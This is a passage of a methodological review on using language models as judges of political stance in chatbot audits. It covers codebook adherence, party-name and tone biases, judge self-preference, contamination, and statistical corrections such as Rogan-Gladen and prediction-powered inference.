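| US protest events | Llama 3.3 70B | 24.5% | 57.0% | 18.5% |
| Violence in Pakistan | Mistral 7B | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% |
| Violence in Pakistan | Llama 3.3 70B | 24.5% | 45.0% | 30.5% |
| Party manifestos | Mistral 7B | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% |
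| Party manifestos | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 49.5% | 50.5% |

The larger model followed the definitions more often on two codebooks and never on the third, which has 49 labels. The test shows that a high score under the normal codebook can come largely from the label names. It is artificial, since no researcher would define a riot under the name "assassination", and a human coder might reasonably assume the codebook was misprinted.

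Fine-tuning on human labels made the models rely more on the label names. It raised agreement with the names' original meaning by 5 to 29 points in all six combinations of model and codebook, while adherence to the definitions rose reliably in only one. Labelled examples in the prompt also had a strong effect. When Mistral 7B received swapped definitions with examples that kept the old labels, its F1 against the new definitions was about 0.02. Relabelling the examples to match raised it to between 0.49 and 0.70. A researcher who revises a definition should therefore also revise every example in the prompt.

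Better prompts do not always correct a model's errors. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, gave nine models definitions, examples and automatically refined prompts for detecting toxic comments. These corrected only 34.8% of the errors the models made with a bare prompt, and errors made with high confidence were hardest to correct. Liu and Shi did much better with the Kavanaugh tweets, probably because they derived their rules from human labels on those tweets, while a general definition of toxicity may not settle disputed cases.

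Casanova and colleagues also supplied wrong definitions on purpose, such as one for hate speech when the task was to find abusive language among gamers. The labels changed, but the models' stated confidence did not fall, so a confidence score will not reveal a mismatch. An easier check is to ask the model to explain the concept in its own words and compare the answer with the codebook. Models whose explanations were closer to the codebook tended to do better on the same task (a partial correlation of 0.41). In a stance audit, an auditor could ask the model what counts as opposing a carbon tax.

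### Good scores with unstable labels

A model can fail the order test while its accuracy stays the same. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights on labeling what one political actor does to another in news reports. The rules make fine distinctions, such as counting the announcement of a hunger strike as a threat, staging one as a protest, and ending one after negotiations as yielding. Compared with label names alone, a codebook with examples and rules for difficult cases raised the average macro-F1 from 0.457 to 0.633.

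The researchers reversed the order of the codebook's entries and changed nothing else. Accuracy on 312 reports was 0.619 before and 0.625 after, but 21.2% of the labels changed. Accuracy barely moved because nearly as many labels went from correct to wrong as from wrong to correct. A researcher who checked only accuracy would miss that the dataset had changed. With three labels, a researcher can test every order of "for", "against" and "neither" using six prompts.

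An overall F1 can also be high when a model does poorly on one category. In Tai and Li's violence data, "other" makes up 6.5% of the reports, so the model's score on it barely affects an average weighted by frequency. They compare precision with recall for each label, check which labels the misclassified texts received, and read five to ten texts from each large group of errors. They then decide whether the model broke a clear rule, the human labels are inconsistent, the codebook is ambiguous, or the case needs a new rule.

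The model had labelled 30% of the "other" reports as assassinations. The codebook told coders to use "assassination" when a body is found with bullet wounds, and that rule did not require that someone had singled out the victim. Adding this condition and defining "other" by what it covers produced the gains reported above. The model scored poorly on government attacks on civilians for a different reason. Nearly identical reports of soldiers destroying suspected militants' houses carried different human labels, so the researchers left that codebook entry unchanged. In a stance codebook, the equivalent of "other" is "neither", which coders usually define by what it excludes.

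### Tone and quoted speech

A headline such as "Minister calls protesters criminals" reports the minister's stance and may not reveal the newspaper's. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) compared models with human annotators on this kind of text. Three researchers gave each of about 15,000 headlines and Facebook posts on the war between Israel and Hamas one of seven labels, such as biased against Israel, against Palestine or against both. The annotators' agreement with one another, measured by kappa, was 0.65 to 0.68. The kappa between GPT models and the human labels was 0.338 when the prompt did not define the labels, and it rose substantially when the prompt included the definitions.

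Banik and colleagues describe models repeatedly making two errors: following the positive or negative tone of individual words, where people looked at how the text framed events, and attributing a quoted speaker's position to the author. The comparison included GPT-5, so the errors are not limited to the models of 2023 and 2024. The researchers do not count how many of the disagreements between models and people come from quotations, so the study does not show how common that error is. The clearest measurement of it is still Claude 3.5 Sonnet's low score in Burnham and colleagues' test of quote tweets.

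Tone misleads judges more on some topics than on others. Chatterjee found that sentiment had no significant effect on the left-right labels of articles about elections or politics in general, the most common topics. It did affect the labels that both human experts and models gave to articles on openly partisan topics, such as Hillary Clinton and the Republican Party. A model can therefore agree with human labels and still make this error, because the people who supplied the labels may respond to tone too.

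Sets of short texts that differ in one respect can test whether a model handles quotation and tone correctly. To test quotation, a set can present the same sentence in favour of a border wall as the author's own view, as a quotation the author endorses, and as a quotation the author rejects. The correct labels are "for", "for" and "against". To test tone, a set can state the same position in mild and in harsh words, and the label should not change. The quotation test is especially important for chatbot answers, because they often set out what supporters and critics say before taking a position or declining to.

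### Strong positions labelled as neutral

*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three open models on tweets about abortion. People had labelled 67.5% of the tweets as against, 16.4% as in favour and 16.1% as neither. Mistral and Qwen each labelled 43.9% as against, and Zephyr labelled only 27.9%. Even if all of Zephyr's "against" labels were correct, it found only 41% of the opposing tweets. The models labelled most of the opposing tweets they missed as "neither". This happened with all three models and all four prompts, and even the best combination of model and prompt labelled only 53.9% of the tweets as against.

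The study covers one issue and no large commercial model. Dai and colleagues' results suggest that abortion has stayed difficult. With a plain prompt, F1 rose from 65 with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 92 with Gemini 3 Flash on tweets about Trump, but only from 55 to 68 on tweets about the legalisation of abortion. Worked examples raised Gemini 3 Flash's abortion score to 71. These scores do not show whether the remaining errors come from labelling too many tweets neutral.

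An auditor should check the direction of such errors by comparing how often the judge and the human coders use each label on a random sample, and by measuring recall separately for "for" and "against" texts. If recall is much lower for one side, the judge will misstate the balance of opinion even if it never confuses the two.

### Party names

An Austrian experiment by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer showed that human coders change their labels when they see which party a statement comes from. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. Each model labelled the same 200 immigration statements as positive, negative or neutral, once without a party name and once with each of four party names.

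Naming the Greens made a "positive" label 13.9 percentage points more likely than for the same statement without a party, and naming the Social Democrats made it 6.7 points more likely. Naming the far-right Freedom Party made a "positive" label 15.9 points less likely and a "negative" label 17.2 points more likely. Naming the conservative People's Party had a small negative effect, significant only in analyses that adjusted for each statement's content.

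The models responded to party names more strongly than people did. In the same kind of statistical analysis, naming the Greens raised positive labels by 22 points among human coders and by 45.6 among the models. The 45.6 refers to a typical statement, while the 13.9 is lower because it averages over all the statements, including those too clear for any name to change. Unlike the human coders, the models also responded to the name of a mainstream party, the Social Democrats. GPT-4o's agreement with the human coders also varied by party, with an alpha of 0.68 on statements attributed to the Social Democrats and 0.37 on those attributed to the Freedom Party.

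A model that has learned from its training texts that the Greens welcome immigration and the Freedom Party opposes it would produce the same pattern, so these results do not show that the models prefer the Greens. For a vague statement such as "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", that knowledge may improve a guess about what the party means. Using it is still an error if the codebook requires a judgment based only on the text.

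Later models also respond to the named source, although the evidence concerns how much they agree with statements, not how they label stance. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, collected 192,000 ratings of statements on social, political and health topics from o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral. The models agreed closely with one another when the prompt named no source. When it attributed a statement to a Chinese person, every model agreed with the statement less, and DeepSeek's agreement fell the most. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) had a model play Spanish voters and rate posts attributed to different party leaders. Attributing a post to a rival leader lowered support for it, while attributing it to the ideologically closest leader made little difference on most subjects.

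To find this error, an auditor can have the judge label each text three times: as written, with party and politician names masked, and with the names of opposing parties exchanged. Masking works only when the name is not the target of the stance. In a text about Biden, masking his name removes information the judge needs, so exchanging names is the more useful test.

### The judge's own lean and its own texts

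Different models place the same texts at different points on the left-right scale. Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024), in *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, gave nine models the summaries of 2,100 news articles and had them write 56,700 new articles. Five of the models then acted as judges and labelled every article, human-written or generated, as left (−1), centre (0) or right (1). The researchers calculated each judge's bias in two steps:

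shift = score of the generated article − score of the original article

judge's bias = average shift measured by this judge − average shift measured by all judges

A judge's bias is measured relative to the average of the judges. If the judges on average place generated articles 0.2 to the left of the originals, and one judge places them 0.1 to the right, that judge's bias is 0.1 − (−0.2) = 0.3 to the right. By this measure, Llama 2 Chat had a clear bias to the right, Mistral Chat leaned left, and GPT-3.5 and Gemma Instruct were near the centre.

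Each judge's bias was stronger on articles that it had written itself. Llama 2 Chat, for example, placed its own articles further to the right than it placed the articles from all the models together. Trhlik and Stenetorp suggest that models recognise their own writing to a limited extent. A model may also use the same associations when it writes and when it judges, so that it chooses the same words it rates as partisan. The data do not distinguish between these explanations, and all five judges are now old models. Until someone repeats the test on current models, it is safer to include at least one judge from a different developer when evaluating a chatbot's answers.

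It is less clear whether a judge's lean makes it agree more with one group of readers. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared three models with annotators from different demographic groups on four tasks. The models' agreement with an annotator depended mainly on how much people disagreed about the text, not on the annotator's group. Pofcher and colleagues, by contrast, found untuned models closer to liberal raters on comments about LGBTQ+ issues. Both results can be true because demographic groups are a poor substitute for party and the gap probably depends on the issue.

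Encoders can also lean left or right. Trhlik and Stenetorp trained two on the same news articles. One gave too many left labels and the other too many right ones, so the researchers averaged them. The test for lean in either kind of judge is the mean signed error against human labels, calculated separately for left-wing texts, right-wing texts and each chatbot under audit.

### Updates, repeated runs and remembered test sets

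Commercial models can change without notice, so *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends recording the model version and the full prompt, but warns that this may not be enough to recover an old model. *Navigating the Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation* (2025) adds that once a company withdraws a model, nobody can replicate its labels. Better models do not solve this problem. Researchers who need exact replication can use an open model and store its weights. Others can keep about 200 texts with the judge's original labels, have the judge relabel them before each new batch, and stop if the labels have changed more than they normally do between runs.

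Some variation between runs is normal even at a temperature of zero. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated their labelling ten times, the two Llama models gave almost identical labels, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels had an average alpha of only 0.78 across runs. Puschmann and Meyer's repeated runs showed that newer models vary less. But Gunes and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash could still give different answers to the same prompt, depending on how the researchers had built the prompt. Running a sample three times is enough to measure this variation.

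The test texts and their labels may also have been in a judge's training data, which would make its score too high. *Prompting and Fine-Tuning Open-Sourced Large Language Models for Stance Classification* (Cruickshank and Ng, 2023) reports that other researchers raised this concern when ChatGPT did well on a public collection of tweets from 2016. All four collections that Dai and colleagues used were public by 2021, before any of the 15 models had finished training. Some of the progress in their table may therefore come from memorization.

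The direct evidence on whether memorised texts inflate models' accuracy is mixed. Casanova and colleagues gave models the first 40% of a text and measured how closely they reproduced the rest. Models that reproduced more were no more accurate at labelling. This suggests that memorisation did not inflate accuracy on toxic comments, but a model could have memorised a text's label without being able to reproduce the text. Gunes and colleagues avoided the issue in one experiment by using survey answers that people had labelled after the models' training ended.

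An auditor can check for contamination by scoring the judge on an old public collection and on newly labelled texts about the same target. A lower score on the new texts may mean that the model memorized the old ones or that the arguments have changed. In both cases, the new score is the one to use. The answers collected for a chatbot audit are new, so no judge can have seen their labels. Contamination becomes a problem when the auditor chooses a judge by its published score on a ten-year-old benchmark.

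## How labelling errors change the result of an audit

An audit's result is a set of shares, such as the percentage of a chatbot's answers that lean left. Whether those shares are right depends on how the judge's mistakes add up over thousands of answers, and two rates determine that. Sensitivity, another name for recall, is the share of left-leaning answers that the judge labels left-leaning. The false-positive rate is the share of all other answers that it labels left-leaning by mistake. Together they give the share that the audit reports:

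observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Missed answers lower the observed share of a stance and false alarms raise it, so the two partly cancel. Accuracy doesn't show the balance between them because it counts both as errors. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's answers lean left and the judge is 90% accurate. The audit could then report anything from 10%, if all the errors are misses, to 30%, if they are all false alarms.

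### Two chatbots with the same lean

Suppose chatbots A and B each give 1,000 answers, of which 200 lean left. The judge finds 90% of each chatbot's left-leaning answers. It also wrongly flags 5% of A's other answers and 15% of B's, perhaps because B sets out each side's arguments at length and the judge mistakes some of them for B's own view.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning answers | 200 | 200 |
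| Left-leaning answers the judge finds | 180 | 180 |
| Other answers it wrongly flags | 40 of 800 | 120 of 800 |
| Share the audit reports | 22% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 94% | 86% |

The audit would show B eight points further left than A, although the two are identical. A significance test would not catch the mistake, because with 1,000 answers per chatbot, sampling error alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one audit in 10,000. Collecting more answers would make the false result look more certain. An ordinary accuracy check would not help either, because the judge would be about 90% accurate on a mixed sample from both chatbots.

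The same error rates can also hide a real gap. If A leaned left in 30% of its answers and B in 20%, the audit would report 30.5% and 30%.

### Errors that blur differences and errors that create them

If the judge has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate for every chatbot, its errors only shrink the gaps between them:

observed gap = true gap × (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Statisticians call the quantity in brackets Youden's J. If A's rates apply to both chatbots, J is 0.85, and a true gap of ten points is measured as 8.5. With a sensitivity of 0.7 and a false-positive rate of 0.2, J is 0.5, and the measured gap is half the true one. When the error rates are the same for both chatbots, labelling errors make an audit miss differences, but they can't create one, and they can't reverse one unless the judge does worse than guessing.

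Errors that vary with the chatbot, the topic or the political side can change an audit's result. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) point out in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* that uncorrected machine labels give valid results only if the errors are random and average out to zero within every group being compared, which is rare in practice. In their simulated regression, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

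*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind on a task unrelated to politics. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology exam questions, and a third, Mistral Large, judged whether each answer was correct. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but by the judge's labels it was 12.7 points lower (interval 7.9 to 17.3 points lower). The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

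*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examines which political positions appear in the texts used to train language models. The researchers had GPT-5.4 mini label documents by their stance on eight policy issues, and checked it against 200 documents that two people had labelled. Its average precision was 77%, but this varied by topic, from 85% on expanding environmental protection to 69% on law and order. The two people also agreed less with each other on law and order (a kappa of 0.66, against 0.89 on the environment).

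If the classifier labelled 1,000 documents as taking a position on each issue, about 850 of the environmental labels would be right and only 690 of those on law and order. The raw counts would be equal, although the first issue really had 23% more correctly identified documents. Ceron and colleagues compare something less fragile, the balance between supporting and opposing documents:

balance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

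If the wrong labels all belong to neutral documents and make up the same fraction of both groups, they cancel out of this ratio. One precision figure per issue does not show whether these conditions hold. With only 200 test documents, part of the 16-point spread may also be due to chance.

The researchers also used a pair of language models to label documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. On news articles, recall was 0.59 for the left and 0.75 for the right. A collection with 100 articles on each side would be counted as 59 left and 75 right, before adding any articles wrongly given either label. Ceron and colleagues found that left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every training dataset, by between 1.66 and 6.29 to one, so lower recall on the left would mean they understated the imbalance.

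Neutral documents wrongly labelled as left- or right-leaning are the greater worry in this study, because about 94% of the documents were neutral. In the largest dataset, the classifier labelled 3.8% of documents left-leaning and 2.2% right-leaning. If it mislabelled neutral documents as left-leaning only 1.5 percentage points more often than as right-leaning, that alone would account for most of the gap. The check of the left-right labels used 81 left-leaning and 64 right-leaning training documents but no neutral ones, so it can't rule this out.

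### The Rogan-Gladen correction

An auditor who knows the judge's two rates can work backwards from the observed share to the true one. Solving the formula at the start of this section for the true share, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does step by step, gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and was meant for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

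true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For chatbot A this is (0.22 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 0.20. For chatbot B it is (0.30 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15), also 0.20, so the false gap disappears. The denominator is J, so the formula works only if the judge does better than guessing. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states this condition.

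The two rates have to be estimated from human labels, separately for each chatbot. Suppose an auditor pools the human-labelled answers from A and B and uses the average false-positive rate of 10% for both. The corrected shares are then 15% and 25%, so the false gap grows from eight points to ten. In Fiedler's biology comparison, correcting with one shared set of human labels also widened the estimated gap, from −12.7 points to −33.0. With separate labels for each model, the formula gave −0.2 points, but the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8, because dividing by a J close to zero magnifies sampling error.

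Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two, before trusting a shared correction. A small difference is only weak evidence that the shared correction is safe. On mathematics questions, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put one 8.9 points behind the other, with an interval that excluded zero.

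A judge can also have the same J for two chatbots and still report a difference between them that doesn't exist. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 for one chatbot, and 0.95 and 0.15 for the other. J is 0.80 for both, but if both chatbots lean left 20% of the time, the audit reports 21% for the first and 31% for the second. An auditor should therefore compare sensitivity and false-positive rate separately across chatbots.

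The Rogan-Gladen formula has the advantage of working with a test set whose label proportions differ from those of the corpus. Balancing the labels in a test set distorts precision, as explained earlier, but not the two rates the formula uses. For stance, which has three labels, the auditor replaces the two rates with the confusion matrix, each row divided by its total, and solves three equations instead of one.

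### Correcting with a random human-labelled sample

Another method skips the error rates and measures the judge's net error directly. The auditor draws a random sample of each chatbot's answers, has people label them, and adds the average difference between the human and machine labels to the judge's overall share:

corrected share = judge's share in all answers + average of (human label − judge's label) in the sample

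Each label is 1 for left-leaning and 0 otherwise. In a random sample of 200 of B's answers, the auditor would expect 24 false alarms and 4 misses. The trusted labels minus the machine labels then average (4 − 24) / 200, or −0.10, and the corrected share is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. For A, with 8 false alarms and 4 misses, the correction is −0.02, which lowers the share from 0.22 to 0.20. This correction is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, a family of methods that combine many machine predictions with a few trusted labels.

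This method needs a representative human-labelled sample. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows by simulation that the method becomes biased when the true share in the human-labelled set differs from the share in the corpus. If the auditor checked the judge on a set of A's answers that was half left-leaning, the average difference between the human and judge labels would be 0.5 × 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.05, or +0.025. Adding this to the uncorrected 22% would give 24.5%, which is further from the truth. The Rogan-Gladen formula would still give the correct 20%.

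A refined version, PPI++, also decides how much weight the judge deserves:

corrected share = human share in the sample + λ × (judge's share in all answers − judge's share in the sample)

This is the simple method when λ = 1 and uses the human labels alone when λ = 0. PPI++ sets λ to give the narrowest interval, so a poor judge gets little weight. It was the most reliable estimator in Fiedler's tests, but it only partly corrected the biology comparison. It estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7, which excluded the true lead of 4.8.

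Both formulas return one share per chatbot. An auditor who wants to know how the lean varies with topic, language and chatbot together needs a regression, and for that Egami and colleagues developed design-based supervised learning. It gives every text a corrected value called a pseudo-outcome. For a text in the human sample, this is

pseudo-outcome = predicted label + (human label − predicted label) / sampling probability

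and for every other text it is just the predicted label. In the simplest case the predicted label is the judge's. Egami and colleagues instead train a model to predict the human label from the judge's label and other known facts about the text, and never use a text's own human label to make its prediction.

If people check one in five of B's answers, each checked answer stands for five. A false alarm in the sample gets a pseudo-outcome of 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.2 = −4, and a miss gets 0 + (1 − 0) / 0.2 = 5. These values mean nothing for a single answer, but with 24 false alarms and 4 misses in the sample, the pseudo-outcomes for all 1,000 answers add up to 300 − 5 × 24 + 5 × 4 = 200, or 20%. A regression on the pseudo-outcomes is free of the judge's bias, however large, as long as the researcher set the sampling probabilities and gave every text some chance of selection.

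The gain from adding a judge's corrected labels to the human labels depends on how accurate the judge is. Egami and colleagues estimated how common a label was in collections of about 500 texts, using 100 human labels for each collection. On misinformation, where the language model was 77.6% accurate, the uncorrected estimate was nine points off, and its 95% interval contained the truth in 0.6% of runs. The corrected estimate had almost no bias, and its interval contained the truth in 96.2% of runs. Its typical error was 4.3 points, against 5.0 for the human labels alone. On hate speech, where the model was 35.9% accurate, the typical error was 3.6 points after correction and 3.7 for the human labels alone, so adding the model's labels made almost no difference.

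The auditor can also choose which answers people label. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) applies active learning, using the model's stated confidence to pick the texts and weighting the results to correct for the uneven selection. The method stays valid even when the confidence scores are poor, provided that texts on which the model is confident also have a known chance of selection.

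All these methods treat the human labels as correct, but stance labels are often wrong. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, handle the common case where two coders label a sample and an expert decides some of the labels. Their estimator uses the expert's decisions to correct the coders' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the judge's. If people label 200 of 1,000 answers and the expert reviews a random 50 of the 200, each expert decision counts 5 × 4 = 20 times. In their experiments, when the coders' labels contained useful information, this cut the typical error by 10 to 17% compared with using only the expert's labels.

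The method fails if the expert sees only the texts on which the coders disagree, as happens in many projects, because no one checks the mistakes that both coders make. Chew and Williams require that the expert also see some of the texts on which the coders agree, selected with a known probability.

### Answers with no single correct label

An expert's decision settles an unclear case only by rule, and for some answers two labels are equally defensible. For these, Nakamura and colleagues calculate the range mentioned earlier, which they call ambiguity-aware bounds. The lower bound counts every ambiguous text as 0 and the upper bound counts every one as 1:

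lower bound = share of all texts that are unambiguous and labelled 1

upper bound = lower bound + share of all texts that are ambiguous

Checking every text for ambiguity by hand would defeat the purpose of automatic labelling, so several language models label the corpus, and texts that receive different labels provisionally count as ambiguous. People then review a random sample and correct the count in the same way as above. Suppose 80 of 1,000 answers receive different labels. In a random sample of 200, people find 8 ambiguous answers whose labels matched and 6 clear ones whose labels differed. The corrected count is 80 + 5 × (8 − 6) = 90. If 200 answers are labelled left-leaning and an estimated 50 of those are ambiguous, the bounds on the left-leaning share are 15% and 24%.

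When the ranges for two chatbots overlap, auditors can't tell which one leans further left without taking a position on the disputed answers. Nakamura and colleagues advise reviewers to call a text ambiguous whenever they cannot rule out another reading, because overusing the label only widens the range, while missing ambiguous texts makes it falsely narrow.

The basic version assumes that the machine labels every unambiguous text correctly, so it doesn't protect against the kind of error in the two-chatbot example. If the judge wrongly flags 120 of B's answers and a careful reader would find none of them ambiguous, the bounds will be as wrong as the raw share. An auditor would need to correct the labels on the clear answers as well as put bounds on the ambiguous ones.

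### False findings from the choice of model and prompt

*Large Language Model Hacking* measured how often errors in machine labels lead to wrong conclusions in comparisons much like those of an audit. The researchers had 18 models, the newest from the generation of GPT-4o, produce 13 million labels for 37 labelling tasks from published social science data. They tested 2,361 hypotheses that a label is more common in one group of texts than in another, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test with the human labels and again with each set of machine labels, and checked whether the conclusions matched.

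GPT-4o's labels produced a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed none in 32% of cases and a difference in the opposite direction in 4%. Averaged over the two situations, conclusions based on GPT-4o's labels were wrong 31% of the time, and those based on the smallest models' labels were wrong about 50% of the time. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the size of the difference was off by about 40% on average.

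This happened even when models scored well on individual texts. On one task, a model and prompt with a weighted F1 of 93% led to wrong conclusions half the time. On some tasks, models did worse than a simulated judge with the same F1 and random errors, as one would expect if the models' errors varied between the groups.

The 31% rate of wrong conclusions probably overstates the damage. The researchers counted a conclusion as wrong whenever one set of labels gave a significant result and the other did not, so a test with a p-value of 0.049 under the human labels could count as an error because a few labels changed. Error rates rose to almost 70% near the 5% significance threshold but stayed well above zero for clear differences, so the threshold explains only part of the result. Newer models should make fewer errors, although the gains from size were already slowing in this study. Increasing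 Llama's size from 8 to 70 billion weights lowered its rate of wrong conclusions by only five percentage points.

These rates apply to a researcher who picks a reasonable model and prompt without looking at the results. A researcher who tries several and keeps a favourite could reverse a result, because for 68% of the real differences, at least one combination of model and prompt gave a significant result in the opposite direction. The researchers recommend choosing models and prompts before seeing any results and reporting the findings from every combination tested. For an audit, this means publishing the gap between chatbots under each judge and prompt, so that readers can see whether it changes sign.

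Even the number of texts per prompt can affect accuracy. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, had eight models label tweets in batches of 1 to 1,000. Six lost less than two points of accuracy with up to 100 tweets per prompt, but two small OpenAI models lost 27 to 36 points at the largest sizes. An auditor who uses batches should mix answers from different chatbots in each one, so that any loss of accuracy affects all the chatbots equally.

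### How many human labels an audit needs

The number of answers people would have to label depends mainly on the smallest gap the audit has to detect. The table shows how many randomly chosen answers per chatbot they would have to label to detect a given gap four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level. It assumes that about 20% of answers lean left, that the judge has the error rates from the example for A and B, and that the judge labels enough answers that only the human sample limits precision.

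| True gap between the chatbots | Human labels alone | Rogan-Gladen, separate rates | Simple prediction-powered correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 250 | 230 | 150 |
| 5 points | 1,000 | 900 | 600 |
| 2 points | 6,300 | 5,700 | 3,700 |

The prediction-powered correction reduces the number of labels needed by about 40% in this example, and by more with a better judge. If the false-positive rate were 5% for both chatbots, about 95 labels each would be enough to detect a ten-point gap. At 150 labels each, ten chatbots would need 1,500 labels, or about 15 hours of work at Burnham's rate.

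The number of answers also limits how small a gap an audit can detect. With 1,000 answers per chatbot, even an audit with a perfect judge would detect a five-point gap only four times out of five. In practice, the gap would have to be larger to be detected that often, because a chatbot's answers to the same question are not independent. An audit of that size should not report gaps of two or three points as findings, however accurate its judge is.

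Lee and colleagues estimate that about 200 labels can narrow the interval for a single share to less than ten percentage points. Their example is favourable because the judge's observed share, 30%, equals its false-positive rate. The corrected share is therefore zero, and the half of the interval that falls below zero is cut off. With the same judge and an observed share of 50%, their formula requires about 880 labels.

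They also work out when the Rogan-Gladen correction is more precise than using the same human labels directly. If the judge is equally good at recognising both kinds of text, it has to be right on at least 85% of each. At 90%, the correction helps only when the true share lies between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' votes between pairs of chatbot answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

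*Large Language Model Hacking* found that 1,000 human labels alone led to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time, a lower rate than with any method that used a language model. Methods that corrected the model's labels kept false positives low, but they missed real differences more often than uncorrected labels did, by up to 60 percentage points. This seems to conflict with the savings in the table, but many of the paper's collections had at most a few thousand texts, and people could label up to 70% of a collection, which left the model little to add. The case for combining human and model labels is stronger when the corpus is larger and the judge is more accurate.

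When the sample of human labels is small, using it alone is safer than filling in the rest with uncorrected machine labels. With 100 human labels and no machine labels, about 10% of the tests with no real difference gave a false positive, compared with 30 to 38% when uncorrected machine labels were added. Much smaller samples are risky even with correction. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023), design-based intervals using 25 human labels per task contained the true value more than 86% of the time on every task, which is still short of the intended 95%.

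An auditor who wants results by topic needs the number of labels shown in the table for each topic. Treating each of the 50 questions as a separate topic would require 150 labels per question for each chatbot, but each chatbot gave only 20 answers to each question. The auditor can instead have people label every answer to the few questions that matter most, or group the questions into four or five broad topics and report corrected shares only for those.

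## How published audits of chatbots checked their judges

Published audits of chatbots rarely have close to the 150 human labels per chatbot in that example. In three of the audits below, people checked a sample of the judge's labels and the researchers published a score. The samples averaged about 24, 10 and 8 answers per chatbot, which is too few to show whether a judge makes more mistakes on one chatbot than on another. Such uneven errors create false gaps between chatbots. Some of the reported effects are still too large for the judge's mistakes to explain, but others are so small that the published checks can't rule out judge error as the cause.

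### Fine-tuned and ready-made classifiers

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, took 89 political statements from the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, and the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey. They put each statement to 11 language models in 30 wordings, three times over, which gave 88,110 answers. A classifier labelled each answer as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. For the left-wing statements and the right-wing ones separately, the researchers subtracted the share of disagreeing answers from the share of agreeing ones. They then combined the two results:

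bias = (net agreement with right-wing statements − net agreement with left-wing statements) / 2

The scale runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right).

The researchers first tried BART, an entailment classifier, without training it on the task, and found it too inaccurate. They then fine-tuned it on 1,320 of the answers, four from each combination of model and wording. A single author labelled all 1,320, so the classifier learned that person's way of separating agreement from neutrality.

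For the test set, two authors separately labelled 264 other randomly chosen answers, with a kappa of 0.68, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The fine-tuned classifier's macro-F1 against the settled labels was 0.93, about twice that of the untrained version, but that score covers only the answers on which the classifier's confidence was at least 0.9. The counts for the four labels add up to 182, so the threshold removed 82 of the 264 test answers. It removed about a third of the full collection.

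The published precision and recall imply that the classifier matched the human label on 170 of the 182 answers, a kappa of 0.91. The two authors' agreement with each other was much lower, but they labelled all 264 answers, including the hard ones that the threshold removed.

The same figures show that the classifier erred toward "disagree". It used "disagree" 44 times and "agree" 51 times, while people used them 39 and 55 times. The bias formula largely cancels this tendency, because extra "disagree" labels move the score left on right-wing statements and right on left-wing ones. Even if all the errors had fallen on one side's statements, the score would have moved by only about 0.06. The most biased models scored around −0.5, so the classifier's measured errors can't explain their lean.

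Discarding a third of the answers is a bigger problem. If every discarded answer was neutral, a score of −0.5 would shrink to about −0.33. The lean would remain, but its size would depend on a threshold that tends to remove hedged answers. Base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions, also lost many more answers to low confidence or to the label "unrelated", and their intervals are much wider. The evidence that base models are close to neutral is therefore weaker than the evidence that instruction-tuned models lean left.

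The labels for the statements were another source of error besides the judge. Two authors decided whether agreeing with each of the 89 statements was left-wing or right-wing, and their labels had a kappa of 0.77. If the two directions were about equally common, the two authors first disagreed on roughly ten statements.

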